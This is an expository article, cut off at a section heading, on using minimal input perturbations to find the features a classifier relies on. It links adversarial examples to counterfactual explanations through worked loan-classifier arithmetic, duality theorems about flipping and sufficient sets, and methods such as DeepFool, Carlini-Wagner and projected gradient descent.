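# Minimal Input Perturbations as a Way to Find the Features a Classifier Relies On

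## The smallest change that flips a label, and why it might explain a decision

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "grant" or "refuse" for a loan application. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which have thousands to billions of numerical weights, and nobody can simply read the reason for a particular decision from those weights. One way to look for the reason is to find the smallest change to the input that makes the classifier return a different label. If a somewhat higher income turns a refusal into a loan, and no smaller change does, then the decision seems to have depended on income. Researchers call such a change a minimal perturbation, and they have used it both to make classifiers fail and to explain their decisions.

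### Scores, boundaries and the size of a change

A classifier takes a list of numbers as input. A colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels is a list of 49,152 numbers, because each pixel has three colour values, while a loan application might be a list of ten. The classifier uses the list to compute a score, or logit, for each label, and predicts the label with the highest score. Suppose "refuse" scores 2.1 for some applicant and "grant" scores 1.4. Raising the income on the form may narrow the gap until the two scores tie, and then put "grant" ahead. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two labels tie for the highest score, and the predicted label flips when a change to the input moves it across that boundary.

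A perturbation is the difference between the changed input and the original. Its size depends on the measure, and four measures, called norms, cover most of the literature. Take a perturbation that raises one exam mark by 3 points, lowers another by 4 and leaves everything else alone:

- L0 counts the values that changed, which gives 2.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes, which gives 7.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) length, which gives 5.
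- L-infinity takes the largest single change, which gives 4.

Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the norm. Changing one pixel from black to white is a tiny change under L0 but the largest possible under L-infinity. Brightening every pixel imperceptibly is a tiny change under L-infinity but the largest possible under L0.

### The search as an optimisation

Write $x$ for the original input, $x'$ for the changed one, $h(x)$ for the label the classifier gives and $d$ for the distance measure. The search is then

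$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') \neq h(x) \ \text{ and } \ x' \in \mathcal{X},$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of valid inputs: pixel values stay within their range, and a yes/no field stays yes or no. The perturbation is $x' - x$. Someone who wants one particular new label $t$ replaces the condition $h(x') \neq h(x)$ with $h(x') = t$, which is the version that Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write down. The answer for "any other label" is just the smallest of the answers for all the possible targets.

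The search makes the change as small as it can, so $x'$ ends up right beside the decision boundary. *FOCUS* (2019), which presents a method for explaining ensembles of decision trees, notes that several solutions may be equally near. It also cautions that "optimal" is meant only in an algorithmic sense, so the smallest change may not be the best one for a person to make in practice.

The label condition is awkward for a computer to handle directly. A label stays put while $x'$ moves and then jumps, so its slope gives no hint of which way to go. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, replace the condition with a smooth penalty:

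$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \, \big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $f(x')$ is the model's numerical output, $y'$ is the target output, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of a miss relative to distance. If an input's output differs from $y'$, its total grows without limit as $\lambda$ increases, so a large enough $\lambda$ leaves the nearest input that reaches $y'$ with the lowest total. In practice they solve for $x'$ with a modest $\lambda$, raise it, and solve again until the output is close enough. Any optimiser that can train the network can also run this search, adjusting the input with the weights fixed instead of the weights with the data fixed. Since the optimiser can get stuck in a local minimum, they start it from several random points and keep the best result.

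One of their examples is a small network that estimates a patient's risk of diabetes, from 0 to 1, from eight facts such as age and body mass index. They searched for the input closest to a patient's own data that would give a risk of 0.5. For one woman, the input they found differed from her data only in her two-hour insulin level. If that level had been 154.3, her score would have been 0.51.

Current methods for images keep this basic structure. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same sum but replaces the squared error with a general classification loss. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds terms that penalise changes irrelevant to the decision, and stops editing once the probability of the target label passes a preset threshold, to avoid accumulating further changes after the label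 has flipped.

### Two origins

Researchers computed small label-changing perturbations before using them to explain decisions. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues searched for them with a standard optimiser in neural networks that were very good at recognising objects in photographs. They reliably found perturbations that changed the label without visibly changing the photograph. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) recount in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, people could not tell the changed images from the originals. Other classifiers often mislabelled the same changed images, even when they had a different design or different training data, and simple linear classifiers had the same weakness. Goodfellow and his co-authors took this as a sign that classifiers with excellent test results are "not learning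 the true underlying concepts". An adversarial example is an input changed so that the model mislabels it although a person would still give it the original label.

Wachter and colleagues arrived at the same computation from data protection law. Lawyers were arguing over whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to an explanation when an automated system turns them down. Wachter and colleagues proposed telling applicants what change would have reversed the decision, for example, "You earn £30,000 and we refused the loan; at £45,000 we would have granted it." Such a statement should help a person understand the decision, contest it, or work out what to change before applying again. It does not require the lender to disclose its algorithm or the applicant to understand it (even a toy network in the paper's experiments had 941 weights). A changed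 input offered as an explanation of the original prediction is called a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues knew of the earlier work, and described an adversarial perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name".

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017) held that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the European Union's Court of Justice found "a genuine right to an explanation" in the regulation. The case concerned a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that giving her a complex formula would not satisfy that right, but that the national court could find it sufficient to tell her the extent to which a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the 2017 paper's proposal,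 although the judgment does not ask for the *smallest* such variation.

### Why this label and not that one

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on philosophy and psychology to argue that people who ask "why?" usually want to know why P happened rather than Q. The philosopher Peter Lipton called P the fact and Q the foil. Suppose Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot. That explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either. A contrastive explanation only has to cite what separates the fact from the foil. This generally makes it easier to find than a complete causal account, which for a network's label would have to follow every weight.

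Minimal perturbations fit this pattern well. The original label is the fact, the new label is the foil, and the perturbation is what separates them. It therefore matters a good deal for explanation whether the search targets a particular label or accepts any other. If a doctor wonders why a classifier called a tumour benign rather than malignant, the foil is "malignant". A search for any other label might return "no tumour", which would not answer the doctor's question.

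Chapman-Rounds, Pazos and colleagues (2019), in *EMAP*, argue that features that make up much of the minimal perturbation must have contributed much to the original label. They reason that an input's label depends on where it lies relative to the decision boundary, and that the minimal perturbation, as the shortest way across, points directly at the nearest part of that boundary. Under L0, L1 or L2, a minimal perturbation also leaves out any feature that no score depends on, because changing that feature would add distance without bringing the input closer to the boundary. This does not hold under L-infinity, which measures only the largest change, so every other feature can change by as much without adding distance.

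I think the argument needs one correction, though a small one.

 

Whether a feature appears in the perturbation depends on how steeply the scores respond to it per unit of distance, which can differ from how much it contributed to the original label. For example, a classifier might refuse an applicant mainly because of an old bankruptcy. If its scores respond steeply to income, the smallest edit that changes the label may be to raise the income and leave the bankruptcy unchanged. Income is still decisive in the sense that changing it changes the label, but it was not the main reason for the refusal.

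A classifier can also rely on a feature that the smallest perturbation leaves unchanged. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For black students, the nearest input with an average predicted grade had a different race, which shows that the network relied on race. Yet when they applied the same network to white students, the nearest such input left race unchanged.

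*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that sorts photographs of faces into "smiling" and "not smiling". The photographs carry a watermark, which is usually bolder on the smiling faces. One counterfactual bends the mouth into a smile. Another leaves the mouth unchanged and darkens the watermark, which suggests that the model has learned a shortcut feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means.

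### The puzzle of the noise

Delzer and Bender's search uses extra mechanisms to keep its images realistic. Plain optimisation on an ordinary image classifier is much less helpful, because the changed photograph looks just like the original and the amplified difference between them tends to look like random noise. Browne and Swift call this the "explanatory divide": the same computation that produces a plain sentence for a loan applicant produces nothing readable for someone looking at a photograph.

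The noise may contain patterns that the classifier really does rely on but people cannot see, or it may reflect a quirk of the decision boundary that plays no part in how the classifier handles normal photographs. Delzer and Bender lean towards the second, more pessimistic view and hold that such perturbations carry no information about the concepts a model relies on, but experiments on the perturbations' contents cast doubt on this claim. Researchers also disagree about whether adversarial examples and counterfactuals differ at all. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) distinguishes them by their relation to the true label and by how strictly the change must be minimal.

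The nearest record that a search finds depends heavily on how the search is set up, even for a tiny model. For example, Wachter and colleagues' law-school network predicts a grade well below average for one black student. The table gives the nearest record with an average prediction under four versions of the search. The data code white as 0 and black as 1.

| Distance measure | Values allowed for race | Earlier grades | Exam score | Race |
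|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Original record* | | 3.3 | 28.0 | 1 |
| Squared L2 | Any number | 3.5 | 28.1 | −0.3 |
| Squared L2 | 0 or 1 | 5.3 | 28.9 | 0 |
| Squared L2, scaled by each feature's spread | 0 or 1 | 3.4 | 33.4 | 0 |
| L1, scaled by each feature's spread | 0 or 1 | 3.3 | 33.5 | 0 |

A race value of −0.3 is meaningless. Restricting race to 0 or 1 fixes that, but the grade average then rises to 5.3, above the usual four-point scale. Grades span a much narrower range than exam scores, so an unscaled distance gives too little weight to large changes in grades. Scaling corrects this, and L1, which favours changing few features, leaves the grades unchanged. Someone who saw only the 5.3 would conclude that the student's grades were the problem, but the last row points to the exam and race.

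For images, validity is harder to define. Keeping every pixel within its range rules out very little, because realistic images occupy only a small part of the input space, called the data manifold. Wachter and colleagues suspected that adversarial images lie slightly outside this manifold, and Oueslati and colleagues therefore require a counterfactual to be plausible as well as close. Changing the distance measure may not solve the problem by itself. Browne and Swift point to work in which changing a single pixel was usually enough to produce some wrong label, and a single changed pixel explains the decision no better than faint noise does.

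We can also require the label change to persist under transformations $T$ such as cropping, compression or rotation, so that $h(T(x')) \neq h(T(x))$ for each of them. This excludes perturbations that work only at exact pixel values. Some perturbations that people can't interpret still pass, since Browne and Swift note that some adversarial images work even after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera.

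Distance, validity and transformations each change what the search returns, and researchers have studied their effects in different ways. They can derive the nearest input exactly for simple classifiers, but for neural networks they have to compute it, usually approximately. They can run controlled experiments to test whether the apparent noise contains anything a classifier could learn from, or vary one part of the search while holding the rest fixed. They can also plant a known feature in the training data and check whether the search finds it, or look for shortcuts in real models. Studies with people address whether the resulting explanations are understandable, which the other methods don't settle. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that the field has focused too narrowly on image quality and minimal change,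 and that an explanation must also be faithful to the model and understandable to the person who receives it.

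## What mathematics says about the nearest input with another label

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For such a classifier, an exact formula gives the nearest input with another label and shows why one feature changes and another doesn't. Many neural networks, though more complicated, behave exactly like a linear classifier in a small region around an input, so part of this analysis applies to them too.

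### The linear case

With two labels, only the difference between their scores matters. Call it the margin:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $w$ holds one weight per feature and $b$ is a constant. The classifier gives one label where the margin is positive and the other where it is negative, so the decision boundary lies where it is zero.

Suppose a lender's classifier refuses a loan when the margin is positive. Its inputs are credit card debt in thousands of pounds, months of rent arrears, and years at the current address, with weights $w = (4, 3, 0)$ and $b = -1$. An applicant who owes £2,000, is one month behind on rent and has lived at the same address for five years has the input $x = (2, 1, 5)$. The margin is $8 + 3 + 0 - 1 = 10$. To reach the boundary, a change $\delta$ has to lower the margin by 10, so $w \cdot \delta = -10$.

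How large must $\delta$ be? That depends on how many points a change of size one can remove. The maximum is the dual norm of $w$, which *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines as

$$\|w\|_* = \sup_{\|\delta\| \le 1} |w \cdot \delta|.$$

A change of size $s$ moves the margin by at most $s\,\|w\|_*$, so no change smaller than $|f(x)| / \|w\|_*$ can reach the boundary. Some change of that size does reach it, because some direction attains the maximum. The shortest distance is therefore

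$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_*}.$$

Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, used a closed form of this kind for the nearest point on a plane under any norm. The dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. L2 is therefore its own dual, and L1 and L-infinity are each other's. For the loan applicant this gives:

- **L2.** The dual norm is the length of $w$, which is 5, so the distance is 2. The best direction is that of $w$ itself, and the change is $(-1.6, -1.2, 0)$.
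- **L-infinity.** The dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, 7, so the distance is 10/7, or about 1.43. Debt and arrears both fall by that amount, since only the signs of the weights matter.
- **L1.** The dual norm is the largest absolute weight, 4, so the distance is 2.5. The whole change falls on debt, because a unit taken off debt removes four points and a unit taken off arrears only three.

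*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives a formula that connects the three cases. Each feature moves in proportion to its absolute weight raised to the power $q - 1$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Under L-infinity the power is 0, so all features with nonzero weight move equally, and under L2 it is 1. As $p$ falls towards 1, the power grows without limit and the change concentrates on the feature with the largest absolute weight. The norm thus sets how strongly the search favours features with large weights. L0 has no such preference. Under it, a cut of 2.5 in debt and a cut of 3.33 in arrears are equally small, since each changes one value and is enough to change the label.

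### Limits and units

None of these changes is possible for a real applicant, because the L1 answer leaves a card debt of minus £500 and the other two leave negative arrears. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) derives the exact solutions for a linear classifier when every value must stay within a range. The L1 solution changes the feature with the largest weight until it reaches its limit, then changes the feature with the next largest. If no value may fall below zero, the L1 solution clears the debt, which removes 8 points, and reduces the arrears to remove the last 2. The L2 and L-infinity solutions clear the arrears, which removes 3 points, and reduce the debt to remove the other 7.

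| Norm | Change without limits | Change with values of at least 0 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | (−2.5, 0, 0) | (−2, −2/3, 0) |
| L2 | (−1.6, −1.2, 0) | (−1.75, −1, 0) |
| L-infinity | (−10/7, −10/7, 0) | (−1.75, −1, 0) |

The search itself must include the limits. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that the main methods of the time ignored them during the search and clipped the result afterwards. Clipping the L2 answer here gives $(-1.6, -1, 0)$, which leaves a margin of 0.6, so the lender still refuses.

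The choice of units is more troubling. Suppose the lender records debt in hundreds of pounds instead of thousands. The applicant's debt becomes 20 and its weight becomes 0.4, and the classifier decides every case as before. But arrears now has the largest weight, so without limits the smallest L1 change cuts only arrears, by 3.33 months. The smallest L2 change is similar, cutting arrears by 3.28 months and debt by only £44. With the limits, the L1 change clears the arrears and takes £1,750 off the debt, whereas in thousands of pounds it cleared the debt and took two thirds of a month off the arrears. Someone who used the L1 change to identify the decisive feature would therefore name debt or arrears depending on the units.

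Wachter and colleagues' scaled L1 distance removes the dependence on units. As Browne and Swift describe it, the distance divides the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far its values typically lie from their median. Changing the units multiplies both numbers by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. The search then picks the feature with the largest product of weight and deviation, which makes the answer depend on the other people in the data. If debts typically deviate by £1,000 and arrears by one month, the products are 4 and 3, and the search picks debt. If debts deviate by only £500, the products are 2 and 3, and it picks arrears for the same applicant and the same classifier. That may well be what one wants, since a £1,000 change is a bigger step where debts hardly vary, but it is a choice about what counts as a small change,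 and the classifier doesn't determine it. Photographs mostly don't have this problem, because all pixel values share one unit.

### More than two labels

When there are several labels, the current label $c$ has a separate margin over each rival $k$, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute the distance to each of these boundaries and take the smallest:

$$\min_{k \neq c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_k(x)}{\|w_c - w_k\|_*}.$$

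Here $f_k$ is the score of label $k$ and $w_k$ its weights. Only differences between weights appear, so a feature that raises two labels' scores equally, even by a large amount, does not affect the comparison between them.

The nearest input with another label may not have the label with the second-highest score. Suppose the lender's classifier also has the label "refer to an officer", which trails "refuse" by 12 points, with a weight difference of $(0, 0, 8)$. "Grant" trails by 10 points, but it is 2 units away under L2, while "refer" is $12/8 = 1.5$ units away. The smallest L2 change now cuts the years at the address from 5 to 3.5 and leaves debt and arrears unchanged. Under L-infinity, "grant" is still nearer, at 1.43 units against 1.5 for "refer". The choice of norm can therefore affect which label is nearest as well as which features change.

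### Curved and folded boundaries

A network's boundary isn't flat, but where it is smooth, a version of the linear result survives. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, state it for L2: the minimal change ends on the boundary and meets it at a right angle. If it met the boundary at a slant, one could slide the end point along the boundary and shorten the line. The gradient $\nabla f$ lists how fast the margin rises per unit of each feature, and at a boundary point it too stands perpendicular to the boundary. So the minimal change satisfies

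$$\delta \;\propto\; \nabla f(x + \delta),$$

which is the linear formula with $w$ replaced by the gradient at the *end* of the change. The other norms carry over in the same way. An L1 change, for example, uses only features whose gradient at the end point is the largest.

The right angle is necessary but not sufficient, because a curved boundary can have several points where the line from the input meets it at a right angle. It is still a useful check. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues applied it to DeepFool, which replaces the network with a linear approximation, takes the step given by the closed form, and repeats until the label flips. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, DeepFool's changes often met the boundary at a slant. Adding a step that corrects the angle cut the median length from 0.15 to 0.10 in one of their comparisons. The uncorrected changes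 did flip the label, but they were about 50% longer than necessary and pointed in a somewhat different direction, so they would also have ranked the features somewhat differently.

Many networks are built from units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. These units divide the input space into flat-sided pieces, and the classifier is exactly linear on each piece. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019) note in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* that if the original input and the nearest changed input lie on the same piece, the minimal L2 change points in the direction of steepest descent. The change then adds only the distance to the boundary to what the gradient at the input already provides. That gradient is a common kind of attribution map, which scores each input value for its importance.

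The gradient and the minimal perturbation can rank features differently once the search crosses into another linear piece. For example, a margin of 5 might fall by 1 point for every unit removed from feature A, but by half a point for the first unit removed from feature B and 10 points for every unit after that. A single extra hidden unit in a network can produce this change in slope. The gradient at the input rates A twice as important as B, but the minimal L2 change is 0.14 units of A and 1.44 units of B, because the steep drop in B begins close to the input. Both results are correct, since the gradient describes an infinitesimal change and the minimal perturbation describes the nearest change that alters the decision.

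Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, describe the general situation. If the nearest stretch of boundary lies outside the input's own piece, the gradient at the input is perpendicular to the imaginary extension of some other flat stretch, where the label may not change at all. They also bound the disagreement. Let $x'$ be the nearest boundary point and $n$ the boundary's perpendicular there. If the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance near the input, then

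$$\|n - \nabla f(x)\| \le \lambda \,\|x - x'\|.$$

The gradient is thus a good substitute when the boundary is close or the gradient changes slowly. Wang and colleagues measured the gap on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. It averaged 8.48 for an ordinary network and 0.41 for a robust model, one trained so that small perturbations seldom change its label. The measure does not correct for gradient size, so part of the difference may come from the robust model having smaller gradients overall.

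They also object to relying on the nearest boundary, because even a small network has many stretches of boundary around any input and the nearest is only one of them. On the ordinary network, the gradient at the nearest boundary point picked out the labelled object in the photograph no better than the gradient at the input did. Averaging the gradients along the line between the two points worked better. This result is suggestive, but the test assumes that a good explanation highlights the object. If a classifier relies on the background, an accurate explanation of it would fail the test.

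### Cheap features and redundant ones

The linear formula shows where Chapman-Rounds and colleagues' inference from a large change to a large contribution goes wrong. Suppose a second applicant owes £500 and is three months behind. This applicant's margin is $2 + 9 - 1 = 10$, the same as the first's, but it comes mostly from arrears (9 points against 2 from debt), while the first applicant's comes mostly from debt (8 points against 3 from arrears). Without limits on the values, the minimal change is the same for both applicants under each of L1, L2 and L-infinity, because it depends only on the weights and the total margin.

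If "contributed" means "would move the margin most per unit", the inference holds for a linear classifier under L2, because the minimal change is proportional to the weights and so ranks the features exactly right. But this ranking measures how sensitive the margin is to each feature, and an applicant who asks why the lender refused probably wants to know what counted against them.

Redundancy is one reason a minimal change can miss a feature that the classifier relies on. Consider a classifier that follows the rule "a and (b or c)", where each feature is 0 or 1, and give it the input (1, 1, 1). Setting a to 0 flips the label. Setting only b or only c to 0 does not, because the other still satisfies "b or c". The smallest change under L0, L1 or L2 is therefore to a alone. Someone who saw only that change would not learn that the classifier also uses b and c, even though setting both to 0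 would flip the label.

### Flipping sets and sufficient sets

The remedy is to ask for all the minimal changes instead of the smallest. Call a set of features a *flipping set* if changing only those features can alter the label, and a *sufficient set* if holding those features at their present values guarantees the label, whatever the others do. Either kind is minimal if no member can be left out. For "a and (b or c)" at (1, 1, 1):

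- the minimal flipping sets are {a} and {b, c};
- the minimal sufficient sets are {a, b} and {a, c}.

Minimal flipping sets explain why the classifier did not give another label, and minimal sufficient sets explain why it gave this one. A hitting set of a family is a set that shares at least one member with every set in the family. The minimal hitting sets of either family are the sets in the other, so each family determines the other. If the minimal flipping sets are {a} and {b, c}, a set that hits both needs a, and it needs b or c, so the minimal sufficient sets are {a, b} and {a, c}. The minimal hitting sets of {a, b} and {a, c} are in turn {a} and {b, c}.

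For any classifier and any input, a set of features is insufficient exactly when changing the other features can alter the label, which means that those other features contain a minimal flipping set. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every minimal flipping set. Swapping the two kinds of set in this argument shows that changing a set of features can flip the label exactly when that set shares at least one feature with every minimal sufficient set.

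*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved the theorem in this form, for a single input. It derived the theorem from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis, which relates the possible faults in a broken system to the conflicts among the assumptions that its parts are working. A year earlier, *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva) had proved a version that isn't tied to any input. Its example is a model that predicts whether a customer will wait for a restaurant table. The model always predicts "wait" if the restaurant has some customers but isn't full and the expected wait is no more than an hour. It always predicts "leave" if the restaurant is expensive and either empty or full. These two combinations of values conflict on the number of customers. Any "wait" combination must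 conflict with any "leave" combination on at least one feature, because otherwise one input could satisfy both and receive two labels. The paper also finds the closest input with another label from a complete list of the "leave" combinations, by choosing the combination nearest to the original input and copying every feature it doesn't mention from the original.

The theorem makes precise what a one-feature change shows about the features a classifier relies on. Ignatiev and colleagues observe in the 2020 paper that a feature can flip the label alone if and only if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set, which makes it part of every complete reason for the label. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) extends this to pairs, showing that every sufficient set contains at least one member of each flipping pair. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature appears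 in some minimal flipping set if and only if it appears in some minimal sufficient set. The complete list of minimal flipping sets therefore includes every such feature, but the smallest flipping set alone can easily miss some.

The complete list of minimal flipping sets for a decision may be long. Ignatiev and colleagues computed it for models made of many small decision trees on six tabular data sets. Decisions had an average of 2.0 minimal flipping sets on a lending data set and 66.8 on a German credit data set. The sets were small, averaging between 1.4 and 3.6 features, and tended to be smaller than the sufficient sets. That makes them easier to read, but a person shown one flipping set for a typical German credit decision would see only one of about 67.

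They also trained such a model to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones, and collected the flipping sets for a real "6". Many pixels near the edge of the image could each flip the label alone. The generator tended to leave a few grey pixels at the edges, which real digits seldom have, and the model had evidently learned to use this difference. Two standard attribution methods had highlighted the same edge pixels but did not make clear why they mattered.

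The theorem covers flips to *any* other label. Ignatiev and colleagues note that the duality fails for flips to one particular label, such as from "benign" to "malignant". Merging all the labels except "malignant" into one restores the duality, but the sufficient sets then explain only why the label isn't "malignant", not why it is "benign".

Flipping sets also ignore distance, since a feature in the set may change by any amount. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) shows that the duality survives if the total change must stay within a distance $\epsilon$ under an Lp norm, and *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) singles out the special case in which no label change exists within that distance. The loan applicant shows how much depends on $\epsilon$. Let each feature change by at most $\epsilon$, with debt in thousands of pounds and no limit at zero:

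| Largest change allowed | Minimal flipping sets | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | the empty set |
| 2 | {debt, arrears} | {debt}, {arrears} |
| 3 | {debt} | {debt} |
| 4 | {debt}, {arrears} | {debt, arrears} |

With changes of up to 1, the margin can fall by at most 7 points, so the lender refuses regardless and no feature needs to be held fixed. With changes of up to 3, debt can remove 12 points but arrears only 9, so arrears drop out of both columns, even though their weight in the classifier is three quarters that of debt. They return when changes of up to 4 are allowed. Even a complete list of flipping sets therefore shows which features matter only for a stated range of change.

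### From theorems to trained networks

For a trained network, finding the exact nearest boundary is NP-hard, as Wang and colleagues note, which means that the known exact methods can take impractically long on large networks. What theory can supply cheaply is a distance within which nothing flips. Hein and Andriushchenko prove that the label $c$ cannot change for any perturbation of Lp size up to

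$$\alpha = \max_{R > 0} \min\left\{ \min_{k \neq c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_k(x)}{\max_{y \in B(x,R)} \|\nabla f_c(y) - \nabla f_k(y)\|_q},\; R \right\},$$

where $B(x, R)$ is the set of inputs within distance $R$ of $x$. This is the linear formula with a pessimistic denominator: it assumes that the margin falls all the way at the steepest rate found anywhere nearby. For a linear classifier the bound is exact. For a network it falls short of the true distance, and Hein and Andriushchenko worked it out for networks with a single hidden layer, warning that the computation grows rapidly with more. Any change that a search finds gives an upper limit on the true distance, and $\alpha$ gives a lower one. If the two meet, the change is certainly minimal. If they don't, a shorter change through different features may exist. And $\alpha$ by itself says nothing about which features would be involved.

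Theory can sometimes predict the features too. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained small linear networks with fewer dimensions than classes. The classes' directions inside such a network must overlap, a condition called superposition. The best L2 change follows from the weights, much as in the loan example. It looks arbitrary because it alters the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with the difference between the old and new labels' directions, including classes unrelated to either label. The changes that a standard search found matched this prediction closely. Their cosine similarity to it (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30, compared with 0.00 for random changes. Stevinson and colleagues had no such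 formula for image classifiers, so they could only test whether the perturbations had the general structure that the theory predicts.

These results don't take into account the inputs a classifier receives in practice. Suppose the lender's form has a fourth box that every applicant so far has left at 0, and the classifier gives it a weight of 100. Training might never have corrected that weight, because a feature that is always 0 cannot affect the training error. The smallest L1 change that flips the classifier's decision is now 0.1 in that box, even though the box has never affected a decision. If the box had varied among applicants and helped predict who repaid, the same weight would have produced the same minimal change, but the box would have been one of the model's most important features. Telling these cases apart requires an experiment to test whether the pattern in the perturbation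 also occurs in the data and predicts the label there.

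## Computing the perturbation: approximate search and exact solvers

Researchers can compute a trained network's minimal perturbation approximately or exactly. Approximate searches follow the gradient of the network's scores and usually take at most a few seconds per image, but they may return a larger perturbation than necessary. Exact solvers prove that no smaller perturbation exists, but they are only practical for small networks. For large image classifiers, researchers must therefore infer features from approximate perturbations, and it matters how far these are from the true minimum.

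### Stepping to the nearest approximate boundary

DeepFool repeats the step for linear classifiers until the label changes. Each time, it recomputes every label's score and gradient, uses them to approximate the boundaries as flat, and moves to the nearest one. The perturbation is the sum of these steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen this sum by 2% because the last step often ends on the boundary instead of beyond it. The nearest rival label can change between steps, so anyone interested in one particular alternative has to fix it as the target in advance.

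In 2015, DeepFool found much smaller changes than the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of equal size in every pixel. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's changes averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 length, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. They were also slightly shorter than those of Szegedy's original optimiser. On a small digit classifier, DeepFool took 0.11 seconds per image, while Szegedy's optimiser took more than 4.

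Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe their method, DeepFool, as greedy, with no guarantee of finding the minimum. For example, it fails on the earlier example in which the margin falls steeply only after the first unit of feature B. DeepFool uses only the slopes at the starting point, so its first step is 4 units of A and 2 of B. This step flips the label, so the search stops. The true minimum, 0.14 units of A and 1.44 of B, is about a third as long and reverses the ranking of the two features.

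### Weighing size against the label

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put size and label into one sum, as Wachter and colleagues later did for loan applications. For a target label $t$ they minimise

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} f_i(x+\delta) - f_t(x+\delta),\; 0\Big).$$

The second term measures how far the target class's score is below the highest score of any other class, and it is zero once the target's score is at least as high. After that, only the size of the perturbation is left to reduce, so the search moves the image back towards the original until the target's score is barely the highest.

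Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of the second term and found that the best gave changes about a third as long as the worst. Two versions based on the target's probability did badly. Near the original image that probability barely changes, so the weight $c$ has to be enormous for the search to make any progress. Close to the boundary, the slope of one of these terms was about 500,000 times steeper, so the same $c$ made it far outweigh the size term. Scores, by contrast, change almost linearly along the way, so a single $c$ works for the whole search. To find the smallest $c$ that still produces a flip, the method tries 20 values, choosing each based on the result of the last.

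Pixels also have to stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them can strand the search, because once a pixel has gone past its limit the slope there is zero and gives no hint that moving back would help. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel as

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

and search over $w_i$, which can take any value without pushing the pixel out of range. At the end they round each pixel to one of the 256 levels that an image file allows. When rounding undoes the flip, they restore it by adjusting single pixels.

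### Shrinking a fixed budget

Many searches, usually called attacks, look for any perturbation within a given distance $\epsilon$ that flips the label, rather than the smallest one. Projected gradient descent is the standard one. Under L-infinity, it moves every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the loss for the current label, returns any pixel now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value to that limit, and repeats. To find a minimal perturbation with it, one runs it with different values of $\epsilon$ and keeps the perturbation from the smallest value that produces a flip.

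This conversion depends on the search succeeding at budgets only just large enough, where it fails most often. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) compared projected gradient descent with an exact solver on classifiers for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. On one classifier, with a budget of 0.4 per pixel, projected gradient descent produced an error on 39.2% of the test images, while the true figure was 49.0%. It was far more likely to miss a flip when the smallest perturbation that would cause one was close to the budget. A method that reduces the budget until the search fails will therefore tend to stop too early and report too large a distance.

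As in the linear case, each L-infinity step changes pixels with little influence as much as the most influential one, so the resulting perturbation is a poor guide to which features are decisive.

### Changing as few values as possible

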